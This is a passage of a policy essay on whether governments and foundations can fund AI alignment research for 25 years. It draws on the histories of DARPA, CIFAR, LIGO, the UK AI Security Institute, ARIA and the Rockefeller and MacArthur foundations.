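In the United States, most of the money for AI research came from the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. In the 1960s it gave a few laboratories large sums and let them choose their own problems. From 1969 a law, the Mansfield amendment, restricted the department to research with a direct military purpose, and DARPA began to favour projects with specific goals. Many AI groups kept some funding but lost the freedom to spend it on open-ended work. In 1976 DARPA also ended a five-year programme on speech understanding without funding the follow-up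 its researchers had expected.

DARPA returned to AI in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose plans included a self-driving military vehicle and an automated assistant for fighter pilots. Funding grew quickly, but within about five years new managers had cut much of the AI work because they doubted it would produce results. DARPA's managers usually serve for only a few years, so researchers on a 25-year programme there would have to persuade each new manager to continue it.

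### Half a million dollars a year in Canada

Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) offered him a fellowship. CIFAR is a nonprofit that gets money from Canadian governments and private donors. At the time, most AI researchers preferred systthat followed a programmer's rules, and thought neural networks were a dead end.

In 2004 CIFAR agreed to fund a programme that Hinton and his colleagues had proposed. It received C$2.5 million over five years (Hemmadi 2024, *'Future leaders'*). That is C$500,000 a year, which at today's exchange rate, and without adjusting for inflation, is less than the £300,000 assumed earlier for a single alignment researcher.

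Such a small budget could support the programme because universities already paid the professors' salaries, and CIFAR paid mainly to bring people together. The programme connected Hinton's group with those of Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants, who gave talks in the morning and tested models together on some afternoons. Students from different groups competed, and sometimes one solved a problem that another had been working on for months.

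In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which persuaded much of the field that neural networks worked. That was 25 years after he joined CIFAR and eight years after the new programme began. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, was a regular at the summer school and later led OpenAI's Superalignment team. The school had more than 2,700 alumni by 2024, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024).

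ArnoldIT's *Neural Networks Finally Have Their Day* quotes a Toronto Star article saying that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are likely to credit CIFAR with keeping the research alive. CIFAR funded them, so they are not neutral judges. Canada's science and engineering research council also funded Hinton, and the 2012 result depended on fast graphics chips and a huge collection of labelled images. The best case for CIFAR is that it kept a small group in contact, and training students, until the chips and data were available.

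Hinton makes a similar point in *Canada, an Early A.I. Hub, Fights to Stay Relevant* (2024). It took a while to find practical uses for neural networks, so somebody had to fund researchers who could not yet show any. DARPA's goal-driven projects did not accommodate such researchers.

### Checking the protections against the failures

Studying only programmes that lasted can make luck look like good design. LIGO had at least four close calls, in 1990, 1991, 1993–94 and 2025. If projects like it had a 70% chance of surviving each one, only about a quarter would still exist. The rest might have had equally good science and equally stubborn leaders, but few people would study them now. Similarly, CIFAR's bet on neural networks is famous because it succeeded, and failed bets get less press coverage.

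The cancelled programmes help correct for this. If a programme had a supposed protection and was cancelled anyway, that protection is not enough on its own.

| Protection | Where it seems to have helped | Where it failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring legal duty | Stockpile stewardship | Missing in every cancelled case here |
| Multi-year agreement | LIGO, which had a single agreement from 1992 to 2003 | An airborne weather radar, whose $91.8 million award NSF ended after about two years |
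| Facilities already built | LIGO in 2025 | The Super Collider, about one-fifth complete |
| Jobs in several constituencies | The space station and, from 1992, LIGO | The Super Collider, with most of its jobs in Texas |
| Small size | Neural networks in Canada | British AI research after 1973 |

In early 1993, a House subcommittee chairman asked NSF's director whether projects such as LIGO took on "a political life of their own" once they started. The director agreed, to general laughter. That October, Congress cancelled the Super Collider, though it had already cost $2 billion and workers had dug 14 miles of tunnel. *Clinton Reluctantly Kills Super Collider Project* (Deseret News, 1993) reported that the $640 million meant for that year's work would instead pay for dismantling the project.

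Even after a research facility is built, someone has to defend its funding. In June 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) was winding down a $386 million network of ocean instruments (ABC News, *Lawmakers fight to stop administration dismantling $386M ocean observatory project*, 2026). Congress rescued it later that month (Mulkey, *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not*, 2026). NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes to cut spending on running its existing major facilities by 27% from 2025 and to move some of them towards closure.

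Having a contractor run a laboratory is not enough to protect it either. A contractor also runs the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, but the White House announced plans to break the centre up. *Congress OKs spending package without protecting Colorado research lab* (Picon and Willson, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Senate passed the year's science budget by 82 votes to 15 without the protection that Colorado's senators had demanded.

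A legal duty looks like the strongest protection in this comparison, but only because stockpile stewardship is the one programme that has one. To estimate how often such duties fail, we would need to find programmes that had one and ended anyway.

### Which protections alignment research could have

A legal duty to report would suit alignment research unusually well. Nobody can safely give an AI system more capable than people a real chance to seize power to see whether it would, just as the weapons laboratories cannot set off a warhead to see whether it still works. A law could require the directors of two or more public laboratories to report each year on whether people could control the most capable AI systems, and to give their evidence. The government could pay for the work from general taxation or a levy on AI companies.

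AI models differ from warheads in two important ways, however. The government owns the warheads and has their designs, while private companies own the most capable models, so the law would also have to give the laboratories access to those models. Warheads also change slowly, while companies release new models every few months. Staff who had to assess each new model could easily spend the whole year on tests and never reach the long-horizon work. To prevent this, the law would need to reserve money and people for research on future systems, much as the nuclear law protects expertise as well as the weapons.

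A long agreement is also feasible. The 40-person team described earlier would cost £300 million over 25 years, before inflation. Grantome's copy of the award record lists LIGO's agreement with NSF at $360.7 million. A government could therefore promise the whole amount without making alignment theory one of its largest science projects. But a later government could still stop the payments unless the full amount had been paid at the start.

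Buildings and local jobs protect alignment research much less. Theorists need little equipment, and a computing cluster does little to keep a programme going because somebody will always want to use it for something else. Forty jobs will not win many votes in a legislature, wherever they are. Spreading the researchers across several countries would protect the work better, because a hostile report like Lighthill's could then end only part of it.

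Small size is the easiest protection to copy, at least for theoretical research. A funder could follow CIFAR's example and pay for meetings, students and visits among researchers who already have university salaries, then renew the programme every five years. For the price of one full-time researcher, it could keep a group of corrigibility researchers in contact even while the subject was out of fashion. This would work much less well for interpretability research on the newest models, which also requires computing power and access to those models.

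## How stable has government funding for alignment been?

Governments have run AI safety institutes only since 2023, so none has yet had to sustain a 25-year programme. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has already been through a change of ruling party. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour took power eight months later.

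### A change of party and a change of name

Labour kept the institute after the election. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses it, went on hiring technical staff for it on short contracts, according to DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024*. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, by then the Labour prime minister, told a committee of MPs that Sunak deserved credit for founding the institute, and called it "a global asset" (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

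In 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". The institute's director welcomed a more focused remit in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Most of the ten achievements he listed for that year concern testing models, building tools for testing them or preparing the government for what they might do. The institute also opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on misuse and the protection of critical systems, with awards of up to £200,000 (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*).

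The institute continued its alignment research after it was renamed. It appointed a head of alignment in April 2025 and launched its largest alignment fund, the Alignment Project, in July. But some of its alignment work, including a partnership with Google DeepMind on monitoring models' written reasoning, concerns current models.

Funding has been fairly steady. DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. CaSE's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) notes that this was the first multi-year science budget since 2022, so a four-year promise is long by recent British standards. But the drop to £60 million is a 9% cut, and if inflation runs at 2%, the 2029/30 budget will buy 16% less than the 2025/26 one, while DSIT's total research budget grows in real terms. DSIT also kept the right to move money away from programmes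 that underspend or disappoint.

Less than a year later, the government promised the institute another £120 million, equal to half its four-year total. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists testing, research and technical standards as uses for the money, but doesn't specify the spending period or how much will go to alignment. If the institute spends it evenly over the last three years of the settlement, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. That would help, but the institute could also hire staff it cannot afford to keep in 2030.

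### Sixty grants and no second round

The Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, began with just over £15 million, and new backers raised this to £27 million by February 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 for relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and team quality, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 projects.

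The projects vary widely. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. A group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying how incentives and information shape an AI system's behaviour, including what it should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model they will get. Shafi Goldwasser, one of RESI's founders, advises the fund, which also covers complexity theory and cryptography. The government is therefore funding theory that may take decades, though asking for "actionability" probably favours projects with earlier results.

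Awards range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. The institute's announcement does not give the length of the grants, but at the £300,000 a year assumed earlier, the average award would pay for one researcher for 18 months, and the largest for three years and four months. A project that employs students or junior staff could last longer, but a researcher working alone on one of Soares's 25-year pieces would need eight awards of the maximum size. The entire fund would pay for his 40-person team for two years and three months.

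In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round of the Alignment Project that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The AI Security Institute later announced that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026 (*The Alignment Project*). The institute expects to offer other academic grants, which may fund some of the 60 groups. But a researcher who hired a student in the spring, expecting to apply again in the summer, had no second round to apply to.

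CIFAR, one of the Alignment Project's backers, also supported Hinton's neural network programme. It spent less on that programme in a year than the average Alignment Project award, but the researchers knew their funding would last five years.

Canada's AI Safety Institute and its Australian counterpart also back the British fund. Pooling money means each country doesn't have to find its own reviewers, and the 60 projects are spread over eight countries, so no single government can close all the host institutions. But the backers rely on AISI to run the competition, so when it decided against another round, Canada and Australia also lost that route for funding alignment research, although they could still make their own grants.

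### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also back it. OpenAI argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* for outside research that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale", which is close to the usual case for long-horizon research. Its contribution also fits the theory of underinvestment, since a company that would keep little of the benefit can pay a small part of the cost and leave the rest to others.

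OpenAI states that its grant did not influence which projects won. This is plausible because the institute already had a selection process and a pool of reviewed proposals when the grant came, and the extra money let it fund more of them. Influence is more likely in later rounds, because an institute that hopes a company will give again has a reason to avoid projects the company would dislike, even if nobody asks it to.

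AISI depends on these companies for access to their models as well as for grants. It tests the models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to demand access. In September 2026 the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered up to £200 million in model credits to a new government laboratory for AI and biosecurity. If AISI's researchers found that one company's approach to alignment could not work, publishing the result might strain a relationship that much of the institute's other work relies on.

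Company money also makes the total less predictable. About £12 million of the £27 million, including all of OpenAI's share, came after the launch, and OpenAI described its grant as funding projects in the current round. A fund with many backers can survive losing one, but if they all give only once, each new round depends on persuading most of them to give again.

### The American institute becomes a testing centre

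The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency. In June 2025 Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie reported for the advocacy group ARI that the Commerce Department called CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. NIST says CAISI's duties also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

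ARI's president, Brad Carson, saw this as the old mission under a new name, and the testing continued. The Miami Herald reported that the centre had made agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind in May 2026, and had renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the new administration. But Carson described its focus as security weaknesses, model evaluation and the risks of American and foreign models. Little in that list would justify spending 20 years on a theory of corrigibility.

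Congress has supported CAISI more than the administration has. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Congress rejected a proposed 43% cut to NIST. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* puts CAISI's own budget at $10 million a year for fiscal years 2024 to 2026. At the exchange rate used for OpenAI's grant, that is about £7.5 million a year, an eighth of AISI's annual budget and enough to fund 25 researchers at the cost assumed earlier.

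Even the White House's science director has told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The think tank IFP suggests that Congress raise CAISI's budget and create a foundation to help NIST recruit and work with industry. Obernolte is also sponsoring a bill to establish the centre in law. This may help it survive as much as more money would, since Lewis found that agencies created by statute tend to last longer.

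Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI made CAISI's position less clear. Later that month Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test results. He noted that the order gave instructions to the Treasury and the National Security Agency, among others (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). His office argued that CAISI's research helps American developers and that the government should let it publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd 2026). Publication did not stop entirely after the order, since NIST has posted CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model released two weeks after it.

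The centre has also had little influence on major decisions. In June its parent, the Commerce Department, blocked two of Anthropic's models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the outcome to a struggle among the president's advisers and says the tests had little influence. Its sources say testing and research have continued as before. The nuclear weapons laboratories are harder to ignore, because the law requires their directors to report every year. CAISI could become more secure if officials had to obtain its assessment before they acted.

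### ARIA changes its plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds risky research. Its Safeguarded AI programme was the nearest public equivalent to the formal work that RESI's founders want. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* describes the original plan, a £59 million programme to develop provable guarantees of safety. Researchers would keep a very capable AI system contained and use it to produce narrower applications, each with a mathematical guarantee for the setting where people would use it. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine learning this required.

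ARIA cancelled that competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's director recalled a senior colleague raising the idea of stopping it immediately. The programme's leaders thought they would probably reject every applicant, because they expected ordinary AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon without ARIA's help.

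ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* explains that the £18 million went instead to tools for mathematical assurance, which other researchers can use to specify and check what a system does. The programme also stopped focusing on a "gatekeeper", a system that would have to approve an AI's output before anyone relied on it. An international agreement to use one had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now describes cybersecurity as the main field for demonstrating the tools. The founding director, David Dalrymple, has become an adviser.

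These changes redirected the programme towards nearer-term uses. The first was sensible if ARIA's forecast was right, because there is little point in paying a team for years to build something that companies will soon sell. Good tools for writing and checking proofs could also help long-term theoretical work. The second change is harder to assess. Governments that are reluctant to agree on a gatekeeper in 2026 may still want one in 2040, and research on it might have made agreement easier.

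ARIA itself is in no danger, since DSIT plans to raise its budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. But its individual projects are less secure, because the agency is designed to redirect money. In ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26*, its chair calls redirecting money when projects fail "the essence of good stewardship". This kind of funder is good at starting unusual research, but it would be a risky sole sponsor for a theory that might look like a failure for its first ten years.

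### Why governments mostly pay for testing

Evidence from Britain and the United States suggests that governments mainly fund the testing of current models and give theory smaller, shorter grants. AISI's own warning is a good argument for doing more. In a November 2026 letter to Burnham, it said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

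Burnham's response mostly gave the institute more urgent work. It is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting and help companies with independent evaluation, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A minister who has just learned of an AI-assisted attack on a government department needs to know what today's models can do, and a proof due in 2045 won't help with that.

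Testing may still help alignment research indirectly. It makes AISI useful to whichever party is in power, which is probably one reason Labour kept it. A small group of theorists inside AISI could benefit from that political support without having to win it themselves, but managers might keep moving them to evaluations.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to also help British companies that check AI systems for others. But they advise against making it a research funder, because they worry about overstretching its technical staff. They would rather it worked with ARIA on one or more large problems, such as AI verification. If the government took that advice, another organization would have to run any successor to the Alignment Project.

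Whoever runs it, a 25-year programme would need many renewals. The table assumes a 90% chance of success each time.

| Commitment | Length | Renewals needed | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's budget from Congress | 1 year | 24 | 8% |
| Senior technical appointment at AISI | 2 years | 12 | 28% |
| Largest Alignment Project award, spent on one researcher | 3 years 4 months | 7 | 48% |
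| AISI's budget settlement | 4 years | 6 | 53% |

The same 90% chance of renewal is too low for some of these. Congress approved the same sum for CAISI three years running, and if each renewal had a 98% chance, the budget would have a 62% chance of lasting 25 years. For the grants, 90% is too high, since only about one application in 13 succeeded the first time. A programme can also replace a researcher whose appointment ends, though in serial research the replacement may need years to catch up.

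### Keeping senior researchers

AISI has recruited well. It has more than 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026) and has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It did this partly by avoiding the normal civil service hiring rules. AI companies often take a week from application to first day, so the institute got permission to appoint specialists without full open competition, as described in the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

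These exceptions are meant for fixed periods. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 well-paid appointments at the institute in 2025, including the head of alignment, each for 24 months. Unless the government extends these appointments or makes them permanent, they will end in 2027, more than two years before the budget settlement does.

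Another disadvantage is that the institute pays less than the private sector. AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advertises its top job at £100,000 to £162,500. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, left for Resolution, an alignment group outside government. Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer in September 2026, but for personal reasons, and she stayed as vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Two departures are too few to show how much pay matters.

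Computing power matters most to researchers who train or examine large models. AISI offers them substantial computing resources and early access to new models, though the 17 days without access in 2026 showed that it cannot guarantee that access. Theorists need much less of either. The government could compete with higher company salaries by offering them permanent posts and the freedom to spend years on one problem, but the two-year appointments that let AISI hire quickly don't give them that security.

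## How long do foundations stay with a field?

Foundations are freer than governments to give researchers that security. A private foundation usually consists of invested money that a donor has given up for charitable purposes. A board of trustees controls it and normally chooses its own new members, though the donor's family may hold some seats. No voter or shareholder can force the trustees to drop a 25-year programme for something quicker, or stop them if they choose to drop it.

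American law requires a private foundation to spend about 5% of the value of its investments each year on its charitable work, including reasonable running costs, or pay a tax on the shortfall. Trustees can meet this requirement by supporting one field for 50 years or a different one every year. The minimum falls when share prices fall, so a foundation may legally cut its grants in a recession, when other funders may be cutting theirs.

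The donor or the trustees also choose whether the foundation should last for ever or spend down, which means giving away all its assets by a set date. Let *C* be the yearly cost of a programme, *r* the return on investments after inflation, and *n* the number of years until the money runs out. The foundation then needs

A = C × (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) / r

at the start. At a 5% return, Soares's 40-person team, which costs £12 million a year, needs £169 million for 25 years or £240 million for ever. A spend-down therefore leaves £71 million for other work, but if the research takes 30 years, the team has no money for the last five. The Gates Foundation plans to close at the end of 2045, about six years before a 25-year programme that began today would finish.

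A foundation that intends to last forever can still shrink. If it pays out 5% of its assets a year and earns 3% after inflation, it loses about 40% of its real value in 25 years, and its grants shrink at the same rate.

### How often funders give again

In *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2022) studied how American funders behave, using 3.6 million tax forms covering 2010 to 2019. They found 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, among 69,675 nonprofit organisations that fund or carry out research. In the later years, research institutions received about $30 billion a year, comparable to what NIH distributes. But universities also spend donations on teaching, buildings and scholarships, and grants explicitly for research or health came to nearly $4 billion a year.

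In a typical year, 69% of funders' relationships with recipients continued into the next year, compared with 8% if funders had chosen recipients at random. A funder that had given two years in a row had a more than 80% chance of giving again, and after seven years the chance was nearly 90%. For research grants alone, 64% of relationships continued, and long relationships again had about a 90% chance of lasting another year.

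Even at a rate as high as 90% a year, a relationship that has already lasted seven years has only a 15% chance of reaching 25. The true chance may be higher, because the rate was still rising as relationships got longer. The data cover only ten years, so what happens after that is unknown.

The figures may also make funders look more loyal than they are. Foundations' tax forms list what they paid that year, so the second instalment of a three-year grant can look like a new decision to give. The data also treat each institution as a single recipient, so a foundation that stopped funding physics at a university and began funding its museum would appear to have continued the same support. The study therefore measures how long funders stay with institutions, which is easier to observe than how long they stay with a field.

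Relationships were more stable when the grants were large, when the recipient was nearby, and when the funder had few recipients. Over half of the funders that gave to a single scientific institution supported it every year, while funders with a few dozen recipients did so in about 20% of their relationships. But the typical grant was the same size after seven years as at the start. If salaries rose by 2% a year, the grant would pay for 13% fewer researchers after seven years.

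Foundations give much of their money locally. About 35% of grants went to recipients in the funder's own state, compared with the roughly 5% expected if grants were spread evenly across the country. The local share of dollars was 49% after Shekhtman and colleagues removed some special cases. Twenty-seven large foundations with a stated mission to advance science still gave an average of 30% of their money in their own states. An alignment institute far from wealthy donors may therefore find it harder to replace a funder it loses.

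Foundations also tend to choose the same recipients. Two funders that shared one recipient were 135 times more likely to share another than two funders picked at random. In 2019, 113 of the 284 foundations that gave to MIT also gave to Harvard. This may reflect good judgement, shared contacts or the attraction of a famous name. Whatever the reason, an institute with ten such funders could lose several at once.

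### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

The best-known case of a foundation staying with a young field began in 1932, when the Rockefeller Foundation appointed Warren Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, to direct its work in the natural sciences. Weaver thought biology was about to advance quickly, and would do so faster if researchers applied the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry to living things. The trustees adopted his plan in 1933. His division had roughly $2 million a year, a large percentage of all the money then available for research in the United States, according to *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987).

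The programme soon met opposition inside the foundation. During the Depression, the yield on the foundation's securities fell from 6.59% of their book value in 1929 to 4.21% in 1933. Kohler, in *The Management of Science* (1976), quotes a trustee who complained in 1934 that the foundation's work had become "too largely an investment in remote futures". The trustee wanted to spend much of the money on studying crime. Simon Flexner, who directed the separate Rockefeller Institute for medical research, objected to mathematicians and physicists dominating research in biology.

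Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who led a review that year, protected the programme. He told Weaver privately not to oversell it, and he accepted cuts elsewhere, including an end to grants that universities could spend as they wished. One of his advisers, David Edsall of Harvard Medical School, expected no quick solutions to important problems but thought that a "slow, painstaking accumulation of knowledge" might prove profoundly important in a few decades. Fosdick became the foundation's president in 1936, and Kohler considers his constant support crucial. Under a different trustee, the review might have ended the programme in its second year.

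Weaver's programme then moved away from quick results. At first it had close ties to psychiatry and included research on hormones, nutrition and sex, which the trustees could easily connect with human welfare. In 1937 Fosdick gave these subjects to the medical division, leaving Weaver free to concentrate on genetics, cells and the chemistry of large molecules. Kohler argues that Weaver could do this because the foundation's other divisions were doing more practical work. A foundation with several programmes may therefore sustain slow research more reliably than one whose trustees expect results from every grant.

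Most of Weaver's grants were small and short, typically about $6,700 a year for three years, with the university paying the overheads. Researchers had no guarantee of funding beyond that, but Weaver stayed in charge for 27 years and could renew grants when the work went well. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, received support from 1937 until the mid-1940s. He later told Weaver that he could hardly have made his contributions to biology without it.

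The length and cost of the programme depend on what one counts. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates it from 1933 to 1951, while Weaver's accounts continue until he retired in 1959. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958*, he puts the total at $88.3 million from 1932 to the start of 1959. About a third went to agriculture, and $48.9 million went to experimental biology itself, an average of $1.8 million a year.

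By the 1950s, governments and companies had begun to fund molecular biology on a much larger scale. Weaver planned the foundation's exit himself and urged it to move into agriculture, where plant breeders could use what the biologists had learned. In 1984 the foundation returned to molecular biology with a programme on rice, which ran until 2000. Researchers had made the first DNA map of rice by 1988 and had first genetically altered the plant by 1990.

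### Who deserves the credit?

Weaver's favourite evidence was the geneticist George Beadle's list of 18 people who won Nobel Prizes between 1954 and 1965 for work connected with molecular biology. The foundation had helped 15 of them, on average more than 19 years before the prize. This is good evidence that the foundation found able people early, but weaker evidence of what they would have done without the money, because a foundation that paid for so much American research was likely to have helped many future winners. A full test would also count the scientists it supported who discovered little.

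In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the usual account of the Rockefeller Foundation's role in molecular biology. García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología molecular revisada*, summarises her argument that the foundation sped up the use of physical techniques in biology but did little directly to create molecular biology, which emerged as a discipline in the 1960s. Governments became much more important funders after the Second World War, and the new discipline depended on changes in the relationship between physics and biology that the foundation did not control. Four historians published replies to Abir-Am.

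García Deister takes the criticism further. Historians often describe molecular biology as the solution to fundamental problems that the foundation had identified in the 1930s. One such problem was how cells switch genes on and off, which François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained for a group of bacterial genes in 1961. García Deister argues that this account reads the later success back into the earlier plan. Her point is useful for judging any long-horizon programme, since almost any good result will seem to have been foreseen if the original goal was broad enough.

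In *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, Rheinberger (2012) gives the foundation more credit for the early years. It paid physicists and chemists to work on biological questions, sent young Europeans to leading laboratories, and helped scientists who had fled the Nazis settle elsewhere. Few places then had instruments such as the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them very fast. Researchers had to travel to learn to use these instruments, so fellowships and conferences spread knowledge that papers alone could not.

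These accounts disagree less than they appear to. The foundation probably had a large effect on who worked in the field and what tools they had, and a smaller effect on the discipline that formed after governments took over. Kohler points out that Weaver's central idea was already common among biologists. Weaver himself wrote in 1936 that a considerable part of the money had bought more research without significantly changing its nature. As with CIFAR's support for neural networks, the foundation probably did more by helping able people early than by planning their discoveries.

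### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

The MacArthur Foundation stayed with its field longer than Rockefeller did, but left in worse circumstances. According to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, its peace and security programme began in 1984 and owed much to the personal interest of Jerome Wiesner, a board member. Over the following decades, the programme funded research and advocacy to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. Some of this work contributed to the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet republics secure and dismantle weapons.

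In 2015 MacArthur reorganised much of its giving into a few "big bets", each with a time limit and a midpoint review. The nuclear bet aimed to reduce the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which make nuclear weapons possible. The foundation gave roughly $100 million to the nuclear field between 2015 and 2020. Then outside evaluators reported that they could not see a clear path from the work to its goals. The evaluators had not assessed the wider nuclear field, but MacArthur decided to leave that too. It announced the decision in February 2021 (MacArthur Foundation, *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field*) and made a last set of grants worth about $30 million.

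MacArthur estimated that it had been supplying about 45% of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. To replace it, the other funders together would have to give 82% more. After accounting for new donors who had arrived, *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) projected a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023. Alignment research is exposed to the same kind of loss because much of its philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving.

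MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) describes what happened to the grantees, drawing on 62 interviews conducted between December 2022 and July 2024. Ten established organisations had received $12.8 million in flexible support, partly to give them time to find other money. Nearly half had found some, but most of the ten still worried about keeping up their existing work. A couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis, while a couple felt confident.

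MacArthur had also hoped to bring new people into the field. Several grantees reported successes, including former trainees who had found jobs at nuclear policy organisations. But a few observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Established experts can often wait for another grant or return to a university post, but newcomers may have to take jobs elsewhere.

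The final grants included $4.3 million for five organisations to challenge the prevailing theory of nuclear deterrence, the idea that countries avoid attacking one another for fear of nuclear retaliation. The evaluators concluded that two years was too little time for much rigorous research. The grantees had built a more varied network of scholars, but the theory had not fundamentally changed. Of the work MacArthur has funded, this is the closest to alignment theory, and the foundation was already leaving the field when it made the grants.

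MacArthur could hardly have foreseen all the consequences when it decided to leave the nuclear field. Russia invaded Ukraine a year after the announcement, and the evaluators later wrote that the programme had ended "at a sensitive moment". They could not measure the long-term effects because their interviews stopped soon after the last grants. MacArthur also handled the departure with some care. In Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees from several of its closing programmes praised the foundation's help, though they said the nuclear field had the most acute problems because its funding base was so small.

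The two foundations' departures differed mainly in who was left to fund the field. Rockefeller left after larger funders had arrived, while MacArthur was the largest foundation still in its field when it left. MacArthur's staff concluded that a funder should have a concrete plan for its exit from the start. In a small field, that plan has to include finding the next funder, because a few years' notice helps grantees little if nobody else wants to fund them.

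### The terms of a grant

Staying with a field for decades is not enough if each grant pushes researchers towards quick results. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private research charity, gives selected scientists long-term support and considerable freedom, tolerates early failure, and judges them on their longer-run achievements. NIH grants have shorter review cycles, require researchers to specify their results in advance, and are harder to renew after a failure.

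The economists identified 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 and followed their work until 2006, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009). They compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won other prestigious early-career awards, such as Pew and Searle scholarships, giving more weight to those whose earlier records most resembled the HHMI group's. They looked at how each group's work changed over time so that they would not mistake a lasting difference in ability between the groups for an effect of the funding.

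Azoulay and colleagues found that the HHMI scientists published nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1% as the comparison suggested they would have without the appointment. They also published about a third more "flops", papers that attracted fewer citations than any of their work from before the appointment. Their topics changed too, which suggests they were trying new lines of research.

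The main difficulty is that HHMI tries to select people who are about to do excellent work, and its reviewers may notice promise that does not yet appear in a publication record. Weighting by past papers cannot correct for that. The HHMI group's higher number of flops is some evidence that selection is not the whole explanation, because better scientists working in the same way should not produce more flops. However, the group also published more papers overall, which would raise the number of both flops and successes.

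HHMI's scientists also received generous budgets and a prestigious title, which may have attracted better students. Because the study compares two packages of support, it cannot isolate the effect of longer terms. HHMI might have achieved less if it had given the same freedom to average scientists, or offered long appointments with little money. Highly cited papers published within about a decade are also an imperfect measure of research that may take 25 years to pay off.

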